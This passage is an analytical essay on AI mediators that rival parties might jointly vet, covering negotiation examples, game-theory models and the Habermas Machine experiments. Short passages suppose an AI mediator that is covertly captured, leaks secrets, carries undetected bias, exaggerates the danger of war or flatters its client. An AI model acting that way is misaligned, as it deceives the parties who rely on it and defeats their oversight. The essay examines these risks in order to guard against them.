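# AI mediators that rival parties could both trust

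## What an AI mediator does and what rivals would need from it

An AI mediator is an AI system that hears each party to a dispute and proposes terms or statements they might all accept. It serves every party and has no power to impose an agreement. Researchers have built such programs since the 1980s, and large language models, which can read and write ordinary prose, have widened the range of disputes these programs could handle. The hard cases involve rival companies, factions or states that distrust each other and would also distrust any mediator the other side proposed. Could they examine one system together, agree to use it, and be right to trust it?

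AI mediation is modeled on human mediation, which the United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) defines as a process in which a third party helps two or more parties, with their consent, to develop agreements they can all accept. The parties usually choose the mediator together, and any of them can leave at any time, according to the notes on mediation from UNCITRAL (2021), the UN's commission on international trade law. In arbitration, the parties instead agree in advance to obey the arbitrator's decision, much as they would obey a court. This makes it riskier to be frank with an arbitrator. A party that admits a weakness to a mediator risks a poor proposal, which it can reject, but the same admission to an arbitrator could lead to an unfavorable ruling that it has to accept. Many jurisdictions bar a mediator from later arbitrating the same dispute unless the parties agree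 to it, and one obvious reason is that parties would otherwise have to be more guarded during mediation.

Facilitation is closer to mediation. A facilitator runs a discussion, shares out speaking time and sums up where people stand. Facilitation starts to become mediation when the facilitator drafts a group statement, a text that all members of a divided group can endorse, as an AI system called the Habermas Machine does. A negotiating agent is an AI system that bargains for one party only. Like a good lawyer, it should hide its client's weak points and look for the other side's. Two negotiating agents can reach a deal without a mediator, but they then have no third party with whom both can share information they would keep from each other.

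### A sale with two issues

Suppose a printing firm wants to sell a press and a publisher wants to buy it. They have to agree on a price and on whether delivery will be in March or June. The seller would accept anything above £80,000 for June delivery. Delivering in March would force it to rent a replacement for £5,000, so its lowest price for March is £85,000. The buyer would pay up to £90,000 for June delivery. It has a large spring order to fill, which makes March delivery worth £20,000 more, so it would pay up to £110,000 for March.

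Each of these limits is a reservation value, the worst deal a party would accept rather than walk away. Each is also private information, since the seller knows nothing of the spring order and the buyer has no idea what a rented press costs. A party's gain from a deal is the distance between the price and its own limit:

| Deal | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| June at £85,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
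| March at £86,000 | £1,000 | £24,000 |
| March at £97,500 | £12,500 | £12,500 |
| March at £104,000 | £19,000 | £6,000 |
| March at £109,000 | £24,000 | £1,000 |

Any March deal creates £25,000 of value between the two firms, while any June deal creates £10,000. March creates £15,000 more because early delivery is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller. Value that both sides can obtain by trading issues they care about unequally is called joint gains. Howard Raiffa summarized the principle in *Negotiation Analysis Supplement* (2003) as "differences beget joint gains."

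The two firms could easily miss it. A buyer who mentions the spring order invites a price of £109,000, and a seller who admits that a replacement costs only £5,000 invites an offer of £86,000. So the buyer pretends not to care about the date, the seller exaggerates the disruption, and they settle on June. Thiessen and McMahon describe a similar hypothetical case in *Beyond Win-Win in Cyberspace* (2000). A regulator wants a paper mill to shut for several months while it installs pollution equipment. The mill offers two months and bluffs about the burden, although its managers have privately decided that they could use the down time well.

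People also lose joint gains when nobody is bluffing. Kersten and Noronha's *Supporting International Negotiation with a WWW-Based System* (1997) describes two users of their negotiation website, INSPIRE. One made a fourth offer that he meant as a concession, but it was worse for both sides than his third. His counterpart thought he was hardening his position and quickly accepted. Neither could notice the mistake because each could see only their own preferences.

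A mediator gets around this with the confidential caucus, a private meeting with one party whose contents the other does not learn. Under UNCITRAL's notes, the mediator should tell the other side that the meeting is taking place but must not pass on anything the party asked to keep confidential. In the sale, the buyer would describe its spring order in caucus and the seller would name its rental cost. The mediator could then propose March at £97,500 without giving reasons, and each firm could refuse. Even this proposal reveals something, because the seller can guess from it that the buyer is able to pay about that much. INFORMS (2008), a professional society for operations research, published an outline of a system that would reveal less. A computer takes in both sides' minimum requirements and reports whether there is "room for a deal."

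### Earlier systems

Developers have tried to automate parts of this job for decades. Sycara (1990), in *Dispute Mediation*, described PERSUADER, a program that proposed settlements in hypothetical labour negotiations using similar past cases and a numerical model of what each side valued. If one side refused, the program either improved the offer or generated arguments to persuade that side to accept it. Zeleznikow (2021), in *Negotiation, Online Dispute Resolution, and Artificial Intelligence*, traces the wider development from templates and fixed rules, through reasoning from past cases, to systems that apply game theory. INSPIRE went online in July 1996 with a practice case about bicycle parts. Its users privately rated price, delivery, payment and returns. The program compared their ratings only after they had reached a deal and, if both agreed, showed them packages that improved on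 it. One Accord, which Thiessen and McMahon described, held each party's confidential preferences on a neutral site and generated a single package for everyone on request. Such tools required people to score their preferences, and Kersten and Noronha conceded that negotiators rarely used them for real negotiations. By the time of *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation* (2019), developers had begun to let people state preferences without scoring them. *LLMediator* (2023) then used the language model GPT-4 to support the parties and a human mediator in online disputes. Specialists in that field already spoke of technology as a "fourth party" at the table, as *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025) recounts. The system in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) talks privately with all the negotiators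 before they meet.

A mediator that works in prose is harder to check than one that works with numbers. Anyone with the code can check that a formula splits the gains evenly, but a language model that proposes £97,500 after two long conversations contains no such formula to read.

### What each side has to believe

Before the buyer mentions the spring order, it has to believe that the mediator does not favour the seller, does not leak what it is told, and is not controlled by anyone with a stake in the sale. The seller has to believe the same with the roles reversed.

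Favouritism is hard to see from inside a single negotiation. Suppose the mediator proposes March at £104,000. The buyer gains £6,000, which beats the June deal, and would probably accept without learning that the seller gained £19,000. A biased mediator could favour one side like this in many sales without making an offer that the other side would want to refuse. Neutrality here means favouring no party, either in treatment or in the terms proposed. The United Nations calls this impartiality and distinguishes it from neutrality, because its mediators typically have a mandate to uphold certain universal principles. Two parties might also think a rule other than an even split is fair. One Accord, for example, treated everyone equally by default but let the parties agree beforehand to give one of them more weight. Rivals would therefore need to agree on what counts as even-handed before they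 could test for it.

A leak would do its damage faster. A seller who learned the £110,000 figure could hold out for £109,000, and would still know it if the talks collapsed and the two firms negotiated again a year later. Human mediators owe a duty of confidentiality that usually extends to their assistants and office staff. For an AI system, the equivalent group is everyone who can read the logs. INSPIRE's designers thought that a user's preferences should ideally stay on that user's own computer, where nobody else could see them. They nevertheless ran nearly everything through their own site, partly to serve their own interest in recording users' activity as completely as possible for research. This harmed nobody, as INSPIRE was a teaching tool.

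Rivals also have to worry about capture, which means control or lasting influence over the mediator by one party, or by the mediator's maker or operator. A captured system could behave impeccably for years and then favor one side in the negotiation that mattered most, so good conduct so far does not rule capture out. UNCITRAL expects a human mediator to have no professional, financial or other interest in the dispute, and to disclose anything that might raise justified doubts. Parties who know about a conflict of interest may still consent to the appointment. With an AI mediator, they would have to ask about the interests of more people and companies: the company that trained the model, the firm that runs the servers, the person who writes its instructions, and whoever pays for it.

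The buyer could run a thousand invented sales through the mediator, swap the roles of buyer and seller in each, and find that the gains come out even. That might well satisfy the buyer, but it should do little to reassure the seller, because the buyer picked the test cases and could withhold awkward results. The buyer has also spent a long time alone with the system and may have learned which phrases draw out a better proposal. And nothing guarantees that the copy the buyer tested is the one that will handle the real sale. If the seller ran its own tests, the buyer would have the same complaints. If they exchanged reports, each would be relying on the word of the party it distrusts. An outside auditor helps only if both sides trust the auditor, which is the same problem they had with the mediator.

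The proposed solution is joint vetting, in which all the rival parties inspect and test one mediator before and during its use, and each has the right to refuse it. Each side would bring tests that the other had not seen in advance, both would see every result, and both would need some assurance, perhaps from secure hardware, that the version running is the one they approved. Parties to human mediation do something roughly similar. They try to agree on one person, use early meetings to judge whether that person's methods suit the dispute, and, if they cannot agree, may turn to an outside institution, which can look for someone who shares neither side's nationality. Software is easier to test than a person in one respect, because the parties can run it on the same dispute repeatedly with only the names changed. But even with equal access, a state with a large AI laboratory would learn far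 more from a month with the system than a state without one, including more about how to exploit it.

### Forethought's proposal

Forethought, a research organisation concerned with how society handles rapid progress in AI, has made the fullest recent case for building such systems. Its series *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes tools that near-term AI might make possible, and one instalment, *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026), covers bargaining and disputes. In its scheme for automated negotiation, each person speaks openly to an AI delegate, a negotiating agent in the sense used above. The delegate reads the relevant documents, asks its client about anything unclear, and later returns with a proposal and an explanation of why getting more would be difficult. The delegates communicate through a neutral third system, which a trusted third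 party would run. This system searches for deals that everyone will think well of. It can hear private information without passing it to the other side, and it may also talk to the clients directly. Where the stakes are higher, Forethought suggests cryptographic security and code that the parties can read.

Forethought also sketches cheap arbitration. Contracts would include a standard clause sending any dispute to an AI adjudicator, which would gather evidence from each side privately, explain its ruling in detail, and in some versions release or withhold money held in escrow. A party could pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or a larger one for human auditors, with the courts as the last resort. Because the rulings would be binding, Forethought expects people to need considerable confidence in the system's impartiality before they accept it for meaningful stakes. One first step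 it suggests is to run an AI adjudicator alongside an ordinary arbitration, using the same evidence, with only the human decision taking effect.

Forethought hopes for large gains, though it gives no figures. They range from higher economic productivity to fewer wars, and include agreements among AI developers who would each prefer to move more cautiously if the others did. Forethought acknowledges that high-stakes negotiation needs security that does not exist yet, and that there is no reliable way to make a delegate serve its client's real interests instead of flattering the client. Citing impossibility theorems in economics, it also accepts that a party will sometimes do better by misleading the mediator, and it aims for a design in which this rarely helps or helps only a little. For now, it recommends practising on small matters, such as setting an office thermostat.

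Forethought worries most about misuse by groups such as price-fixing rings, coup plotters and AI companies colluding against everyone else, since a system that lets two parties share secrets safely and find a deal would serve them just as well. It also fears that automated dealing could displace the social ties that now reward people for behaving decently. It answers that better coordination would also help the rest of society organise against such groups, and that somebody will build these tools anyway, so careful people should start early. The first argument depends on who gets the tools first. Large, scattered publics have more to gain in principle, because small groups with a clear common interest already find one another fairly easily. But Forethought expects governments and the wider public to adopt the tools more slowly than business, and thinks that by default the benefits may go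 disproportionately to the wealthy. It calls the overall balance an open question.

Joint vetting protects the parties from each other, but it doesn't protect people outside the deal. A mediator that both sides trust is as useful to two companies that want to fix a price as it is to two states that want a ceasefire. Protecting outsiders would require giving them some right of inspection, and each such right gives the parties another reason to withhold information from the mediator.

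## Game theory: what a mediator with no power can achieve

If a mediator without power could do nothing for rivals, they would have little reason to inspect one together. Economists and political scientists have studied what such a mediator can achieve by using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In their models, the mediator usually has no troops, no money and no information beyond what the parties tell it. It can listen to each side in private, make proposals and leave. This prevents war in some disputes where direct talks between the parties could not, and achieves nothing in others, depending largely on what the parties are hiding.

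### Choosing a deal when nothing is secret

Suppose the two firms in the sale of the printing press knew each other's limits for March delivery, £85,000 for the seller and £110,000 for the buyer. Any price in between would leave both better off than no deal, so they would still need a way to choose one. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule now called the Nash bargaining solution. The parties choose the deal with the largest product of their gains, each measured against what that party would get without a deal. At £97,500 each firm gains £12,500, and the product is about 156 million. At £104,000 the gains are £19,000 and £6,000, and the product is 114 million. An even split of the June deal gives only 25 million.

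Nash proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions. It never picks a deal when another would be better for both parties. It treats parties in identical positions identically. Its choice does not depend on the units in which each party measures its gains. Ruling out deals that it would not have picked does not change its choice. Economists have argued most about the last condition.

The rule favours whichever side would do better without a deal. If a war would give one side 0.7 of a resource worth 1 and the other side nothing, the rule divides only the 0.3 that peace saves, and the stronger side ends up with 0.85. The rule also assumes that the parties report their limits truthfully. A buyer who reported a limit of £100,000 instead of £110,000 would lower the price from £97,500 to £92,500, and the seller could similarly gain by exaggerating its costs. If the buyer claimed £95,000 and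 the seller £100,000, the mediator would find no deal, although there was £25,000 to share.

### Why secrets cause wars that neither side wants

The same problem can start a war. Suppose two sides dispute a resource worth 1, and a war would destroy 0.3 of it. Each side is strong or weak with equal probability and knows only its own strength. A strong side that fights a weak one takes all of the remaining 0.7, while evenly matched sides get 0.35 each on average.

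If both strengths were public, the two sides would never need to fight. Equals could take half each. A strong side could take 0.7 and leave 0.3 to a weak one, which would get nothing from a war. But a strong side that knows only its own strength will refuse an even split. Its opponent is equally likely to be weak or strong, so it expects 0.525 from war, the average of 0.7 against a weak opponent and 0.35 against a strong one. Announcing its strength wouldn't help, because a weak side would make the same announcement. With no information about either side's strength, the best available proposal is to give one named side 0.7 and the other 0.3. The favoured side always accepts and the other accepts only if it is weak, so they fight half the time.

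This example adds numbers to the model in *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015). The mediator meets each side alone, asks whether it is strong or weak, and then either proposes a split or withdraws. Both sides know the mediator's rule in advance, but neither learns what the other reported. A proposal takes effect only if both accept it, and otherwise there is war.

The revelation principle, a result by the economist Roger Myerson, justifies modelling talks as one question and one answer, even though real talks are much more complicated. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) explain the idea in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. For any bargaining procedure and the way people would play it, a mediator could ask each person for their private information, work out the moves each would have made, and go straight to the result. Anyone with a reason to lie to this mediator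 would already have had a reason to play the original procedure differently. So if no scheme with honest reports can push the risk of war below some level, no other format of talks can either, however long or elaborate.

Hörner and colleagues' formulas give the best rule for the example. The table compares its results with the best the two sides can achieve when they honestly tell each other their strengths, so that every proposal reveals who is weak.

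| Reported strengths | Confidential mediator | Open talks |
|---|---|---|
| Weak and weak | 0.5/0.5 | 0.5/0.5 |
| Strong and weak | 0.7/0.3 with probability 0.625, otherwise 0.5/0.5 | 0.7/0.3 |
| Strong and strong | 0.5/0.5 with probability 0.5, otherwise withdrawal and war | 0.5/0.5 with probability 0.2, otherwise war |
| Overall probability of war | 12.5% | 20% |

Two strong sides meet a quarter of the time, and the confidential mediator abandons half of those meetings, which gives the 12.5%.

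### Checking the incentives

The mediator can't verify anything it hears, so its rule works only if neither side can do better by lying. These are the average payoffs when the opponent is honest:

| Side and strategy | Against a weak opponent | Against a strong opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, honest | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.4375 |
| Weak, claims to be strong | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |
| Strong, honest | 0.625 | 0.425 | 0.525 |
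| Strong, claims to be weak, then fights | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.525 |

An honest weak side receives 0.5 from a weak opponent. From a strong one, it receives 0.3 with probability 0.625 and 0.5 with probability 0.375, which averages 0.375. If it claims to be strong, it receives either 0.7 or 0.5 from a weak opponent. But if the opponent is strong, the mediator hears two claims of strength and leaves half the time, and the weak side loses everything in the war that follows. On average, the weak side does exactly as well by lying as by telling the truth.

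A strong side must also be willing to accept the mediator's proposal. If the proposal is 0.7, the strong side can tell that its opponent is weak, but war would also bring it 0.7, so it has no reason to refuse. If the proposal is half, it can't tell whether its opponent is weak. The mediator proposes half 37.5% of the time when a strong side faces a weak one, and 50% of the time when it faces another strong one. The chance that the opponent is weak is therefore 37.5 out of 87.5, or 3/7. War would be worth 3/7 × 0.7 + 4/7 × 0.35, which is 0.5, the same as the proposal. Pretending to be weak doesn't help a strong side. After that lie, its best course is to reject every proposal and fight, which brings 0.525, the same as honesty.

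A weak side accepts every proposal. When it is offered 0.3, it can infer that its opponent is strong and that it would get nothing from a war. An offer of half is more than it could win by fighting any opponent.

Nearly all of these comparisons end in ties. The mediator could make honesty strictly better by withdrawing slightly more often and proposing fewer even splits between unequal sides, but this would lead to a little more war. The ties make the scheme fragile. A strong side that put the chance of a weak opponent at 55% instead of 50% would value war at about 0.517 after hearing a proposal of half, so it would refuse the proposal. Real rivals seldom agree on such probabilities, so a practical mediator would need a margin for error and would prevent fewer wars than the ideal one. A later section describes laboratory experiments in which people played a version of this game.

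Hörner and colleagues prove that the best mediator in their model always prevents as many wars as the best arbitrator, who can enforce a settlement. An arbitrator in the same position would order 0.625 for a strong side and 0.375 for a weak one, and would still have to let two strong sides fight half the time. A strong side that was free to refuse 0.625 would do so, because the offer would reveal that its opponent was weak and that war would bring 0.7. The mediator instead proposes sometimes 0.7 and sometimes 0.5 for the strong side, which also averages 0.625. The strong side accepts 0.7 because war would bring no more, and it accepts 0.5 because that proposal does not reveal whether its opponent is weak.

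### Secrecy and the willingness to leave

The mediator does better than open talks only because it keeps some information secret. A strong side that learned its opponent was weak would never settle for half. The weak side would then get 0.3 from every strong opponent and could expect only 0.4 overall from being honest. If the mediator still abandoned just half of the meetings between strong sides, a weak side could expect 0.475 from lying. The mediator would have to abandon 80% of those meetings to remove the incentive to lie, which is why the risk of war rises to 20%.

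This suggests that an AI mediator should be a public program with private inputs. Both sides can safely know the rule, including all its probabilities. Neither may see the other's report, and neither may see the random numbers that select a proposal, because a strong side that could see them would refuse some of the even splits.

The value of the secrecy depends on the dispute. In the example, a strong side gains 0.2 by fighting a weak opponent instead of taking half, and loses 0.15 by fighting a strong one, so the ratio of gain to loss is 4/3. When this ratio is at least 1, the mediator beats open talks only if the odds that a side is strong lie between half the ratio and the full ratio. In the example, that is a probability between 40% and about 57%. Below 40%, open talks do equally well. Above 57%, strong sides are wary enough of each other to accept half without help. When war is so destructive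 that the ratio falls below 1, the mediator does better than open talks wherever there is a risk of war.

The other requirement is harder to accept. When two strong sides have honestly reported their strength, the mediator must leave half the time, even though it knows that proposing an even split would bring peace, since each side would get only 0.35 from a war. If it always proposed an even split in such cases, a weak side could claim to be strong at no risk and average 0.5625 instead of 0.4375. Every weak side would then lie, and the reports would become worthless. Hörner and colleagues conclude that mediators who cannot commit to leaving may be no more useful than direct talks.

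Some human mediators do seem able to leave. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, interviewed Gianluca Esposito of the Council of Europe, a veteran of several international mediations, who confirmed that mediators see the importance of a credible threat to quit. Not every mediator has to be able to leave, though. If a quarter of the mediators in the example could never bring themselves to do so, and the parties couldn't tell which ones, the rest could leave two-thirds of the time instead of half, and the probability of war would still be 12.5%.

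Software can follow such a rule without exception, but its withdrawal matters only if nobody can replace it. Once the mediator has withdrawn, each strong side can infer that the other is strong too, and both would now prefer an even split to war. A human mediator with a reputation is hard to replace during a crisis, whereas the parties could start a second copy of a program in minutes. If they expected to do so, a weak side would risk little by claiming to be strong. Meirowitz and colleagues find that mediation still works if there is some chance of renegotiation after it fails, provided the chance is not too large. Rivals who adopted an AI mediator would therefore have to bind themselves not to restart it, and they would be most tempted to break that promise right after it withdrew.

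### When the secret is how much a side can bear

In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) get a much more pessimistic result by changing which information is private. In their model, everyone knows the odds of victory, but only the country itself knows its cost of fighting. Suppose the first country has a 40% chance of winning a prize worth 1, and war would cost it 0.1. The second country's cost is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, so war is worth 0.5 or 0.1 to it, respectively. The first country makes one demand, which the second accepts or rejects.

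The second country will accept a demand for 0.5 whatever its costs. It will accept a demand for 0.9 only if its costs are high. If they are low, it will go to war, which is worth 0.3 to the first country. Demanding 0.9 is therefore worth 0.6 on average, more than the certain 0.5, so the first country demands 0.9 and accepts a 50% risk of war.

A mediator could prevent this only by persuading the first country to demand less when the second has low costs. But a second country with high costs would then tell the mediator that its costs were low, to gain 0.4. If the mediator passes nothing on, the first country demands 0.9 as before. Fey and Ramsay prove more generally that if each side can always choose war, and the mediator knows only what the parties tell it, every outcome the parties can reach through the mediator they could also have reached by themselves.

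Their proof includes a way for the two sides to replace the mediator's lottery. Each side announces a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If either side chose its number at random, the result is random too, so neither can steer it. This method cannot reproduce the mediator's secrecy, but here the sides don't need it. An opponent's strength affects what a side would win in a war, so a strong side that is unsure of its opponent's strength may settle for half. An opponent's cost of war doesn't affect what a side would win, so, as Meirowitz and colleagues point out, the mediator gains nothing by concealing it.

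So a mediator who knows only what the parties tell it may be able to help with hidden weapons, but it would need information of its own to help with hidden resolve. Fey and Ramsay cite the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, when the American envoy Robert Gates shared findings from US intelligence and war games with both governments to convince them that neither would benefit from a war. An AI mediator might contribute satellite images or its own simulations. It would have more trouble finding out how many casualties a government was prepared to accept if the government wanted to keep that secret.

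Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, find an equally sharp division among competing firms that report to a mediator and receive recommended prices. If the firms are hiding their production costs, no mediator can get informative reports out of them. A firm with high costs wants to charge more but benefits less when its rivals charge more, because it earns a smaller margin on each sale. If the firms are hiding how strong demand for their product is, a mediator can succeed, provided the weakest possible demand is far enough below the average. A firm that admits to weak demand faces lower prices from its rivals but learns more about what they will do, which can make honesty worthwhile. By this account, whether an AI mediator would help the price-fixing rings that worry Forethought depends on what their members privately know.

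### Sales that no mediator can rescue

Sales can fail for the same reason wars happen, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mediator can fully prevent these failures. Their theorem covers a seller and a buyer who each know privately what an object is worth to them, where the possible values spread continuously over overlapping ranges. No procedure can at once make honesty worthwhile, keep both parties willing to take part, need no outside money, and produce a sale every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does. A more intelligent mediator would not change the result, because the obstacle is the parties' incentive to misreport what the object is worth to them.

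For example, if each party's value is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100,000, even the best possible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least £25,000. A simple procedure achieves this limit. Both parties write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Both bluff, so a seller who values the object at £40,000 asks for about £51,700, and a buyer who values it at £60,000 offers about £48,300. They don't trade, even though a sale would have created £20,000 of value.

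This procedure, the best possible, misses the least valuable 44% of worthwhile sales. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average gain per meeting would be about £16,700. The procedure achieves about £14,100, or 84% of that. An outsider could pay the parties enough to make every worthwhile sale happen, but the subsidy would have to average about £16,700 per meeting, as much as the entire gain from the sales.

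An intermediary who wants to make money does far more harm. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a profit-maximizing broker who controls the only channel between the parties would arrange a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least £50,000. Half of the possible gains would be lost. Rivals should therefore care how the operator of an AI mediator gets paid, even if they are sure it favours neither side.

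The theorem has exceptions. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. The theorem also wouldn't apply if the mediator could check the parties' claims, for instance in their accounts. And it assumes that people know what a deal is worth to them. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) drops that assumption. Its mediator goes back and forth between the parties, helps each of them gradually discover what a settlement would be worth, and proposes terms along the way. This always allows an efficient settlement, which a one-step procedure can't achieve. Many real negotiators probably start out unsure of their own interests, like the user of INSPIRE whose concession made both sides worse off, and an AI mediator could spend a long time with each of them.

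### Whether easier peace encourages arming

All of these models assume a dispute already exists. Meirowitz and colleagues ask how the prospect of talks affects the earlier decision to arm. War is the main penalty for arming, so anything that makes war less likely might lead more governments to arm.

In their model each side first decides in secret whether to pay for arms that would make it strong. To continue with the earlier numbers, suppose that arms cost 0.125. If there are no talks, the two sides simply submit their demands at the same moment. A strong side demands 0.7 and a weak one demands 0.3, with any remainder split equally, so war breaks out whenever both are strong. Their formulas then give the following results:

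| Arrangement | Chance that each side arms | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|
| No talks | 50% | 25% |
| Open talks that let two strong sides settle one time in ten | 56% | 28% |
| Confidential mediation | 44% | 16% |

Open talks reduce the danger of war once both sides have armed. But this makes arming more attractive, so more sides do it, and the additional disputes between two strong sides cause more wars than the talks prevent. Confidential mediation discourages arming, because a strong side gets no more from the mediator than it could get by fighting, while a weak side sometimes gets half even from a strong opponent. This happens even if the mediator is only trying to settle the dispute at hand. Meirowitz and colleagues show that a mediator with an explicit mandate to discourage arming, but no extra money or information, could do no better.

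Basing policy on the exact figures would be rash. The comparison holds when arms are neither very cheap nor very expensive (a cost between about 0.114 and 0.14 in this example). The model also assumes that arming is secret, so it leaves out deterrence, which works only if the other side can see the weapons. Still, the model is a reason to judge a mediator by more than the disputes it settles, since a design that looks successful in each crisis could be making crises more common.

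### Whether anyone would believe a mediator that wants peace

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that even a mediator with its own information would have trouble getting anyone to believe it if it only wanted peace. Fey and Ramsay's example illustrates this if we add a mediator whose evidence about the second country's costs is right 80% of the time. If the mediator reports that the costs are high, the first country will demand 0.9, with a 20% risk of war. If it reports that they are low, the first country will demand 0.5, and there will be no war. A mediator who only wants peace would therefore report low costs every time. The first country knows this, so it ignores the mediator and demands 0.9.

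A mediator who also wants the first country to get a large share will report the evidence truthfully, because when the evidence points to high costs, it would like that country to press its advantage. The first country can therefore believe the mediator when it reports low costs and advises a concession. The bias has to be moderate, because an extreme partisan would prefer war to a concession and would hide evidence of danger. Kydd applies the argument to two cases. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, had Argentina's rulers told, correctly, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands, but Haig sympathized with Britain and they did not believe the warning. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade during NATO's bombing campaign, and Russia warned Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Milosevic accepted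 NATO's terms, which Kydd attributes to Russia's known sympathy for Serbia.

Other theorists disagree about how much bias matters. *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* combines a model with statistics on real disputes and concludes that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. The section on human mediation below covers further evidence.

Whether or not Kydd is right about diplomats, his argument depends on a mediator that decides what to report after seeing the evidence. He dismisses the mediator in Myerson's theory as "really an automaton", and objects that a real mediator who wanted peace would never cause a conflict it knew how to prevent. This is a fair criticism of a theory about diplomats, but an automaton is close to what an AI mediator should be designed to be. If both sides know that a program always reports what its evidence shows, they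 don't need to consider its motives, and they can believe it even if it is unbiased. They can also rely on it to carry out its duty to leave when both claim to be strong, as long as nobody can simply restart it.

A language model by itself does not meet this standard, because it contains no rule that the parties could read. If its developers trained it to bring people to agreement, it might learn to exaggerate the danger of war, and a party that noticed this in testing would be right to discount its warnings, as Kydd predicts. One way to limit the problem would be to have the model hold the conversations and summarize each side's position, and have a short conventional program that both sides could read choose the proposal, though they would still have to trust the summaries.

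They would also have to trust the evidence. If the mediator's satellite images came from a government, that government, like Kydd's mediator, would have its own reasons to slant what it passed on. A fixed program would then include the slanted evidence in its reports, even if it followed its rules exactly.

A known program could still be unfair. *Biased Mediation*, a theoretical study of which mediators rivals will accept, finds that a biased mediator can prevent as many wars as an unbiased one, provided the bias is mild enough for both sides to accept it. The biased mediator gives its favourite a larger share of the resource and compensates the other side with a better chance of a peaceful settlement. Rivals who tested a mediator by counting the simulated wars it prevented could therefore miss the bias, and would have to compare what each side received to detect it.

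## Experiments on finding common ground in divided groups

The mediators in these models need little from each side, sometimes only one word. People in real disputes explain themselves in paragraphs, and a mediator has to turn them into a text that both sides can accept. Researchers at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to do this and tested it on thousands of people in the UK. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom they credit with the idea that rational people who debate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

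In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the system as a mediator that works entirely by caucus, meaning it communicates with each participant separately. It mediates differences of opinion rather than disputes over prices or territory. Its users discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 to produce a non-binding group statement.

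### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

A group usually has five members, who spend about an hour on three questions and never talk to each other. Each question goes through the same steps:

1. Each member has five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model, the generative model, reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A second model, the reward model, predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the candidates.
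4. The program treats the predicted rankings as ballots, runs an election and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to obtain several statements.
5. The members rate and rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
7. The machine drafts revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques, and the members rank these too.
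8. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the candidate statements in pairs. A statement that would beat each of the others wins. If no statement does (for example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), the rule compares the strength of the chains of victories that connect the statements. Near-identical statements cannot split the vote, which matters when one model writes all 16.

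The system's predecessor, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), chose drafts by predicted scores instead of an election. A reward model predicted how strongly each member would agree with a draft, and the system usually chose the draft with the highest average. An election can select a different draft. Suppose four members would give statement A a score of 5 out of 7 and statement B a 4, while the fifth would give A a 1 and B a 7. B has the higher average, 4.6 against 4.2, but A wins an election by four votes to one. Averaging takes account of how much the fifth member dislikes A, but it also rewards people who exaggerate. An election removes that reward but ignores how strongly people object. Bakker and colleagues also tried choosing the draft that the least satisfied member would like best,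 which would be B in this example. In their experiments, the choice among such scoring rules made no reliable difference to how people rated the results.

### How DeepMind trained it

Both parts of the machine started as versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, which the researchers trained further on examples of this task. The method dates from the 2022 project, in which Bakker and colleagues wrote 152 questions about British public policy and had Chinchilla generate 3,500 more in the same style. They discarded duplicates and questions likely to draw out extremist views, which left 2,922. Groups of people wrote opinions on these questions, the model drafted statements, and the same people rated each draft for quality and for how much they agreed with it.

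The researchers trained the generative model on drafts that people had rated highly for writing quality, whatever position the drafts took, so that it would keep producing a variety of positions. They trained the reward model on the agreement ratings. The improved models then wrote drafts for new groups, and the researchers used those groups' ratings in another round of training.

The training data for the Habermas Machine came from 2,473 people in 578 groups and covered 1,630 questions. Its generative model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and its reward model has 1.4 billion. Whenever a group member ranked one statement above another, that ranking was used to train the reward model to give the preferred statement a higher score for someone with that member's opinion. The probability of preferring statement A to statement B is modeled as 1/(1 + e^−d), where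 d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 in A's favor gives about 73%.

To test whether a system trained this way had simply learned to write agreeable prose that would please any British group, Bakker and colleagues secretly withheld one or two members' opinions from it. Those members agreed with the resulting statements less than the others did, by about half a point on the seven-point scale, but rated the quality of the writing about the same. So the statements depended on what the particular members had written. Rivals could test a mediator the same way, by removing one party's submission and seeing what changed.

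### Comparison with human writers

In the 2022 experiments, people preferred the model's best draft to the best opinion by another member of their group 65% of the time. This was an easy test for the model, because nobody had written those opinions to win agreement. Tessler and colleagues ran a harder test with 439 people in 75 groups, picking one member of each group at random to act as mediator. The mediators were trained to write group statements and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay for statements their group preferred. The other members then compared one statement from their human mediator with one from the machine, without a round of critiques for either.

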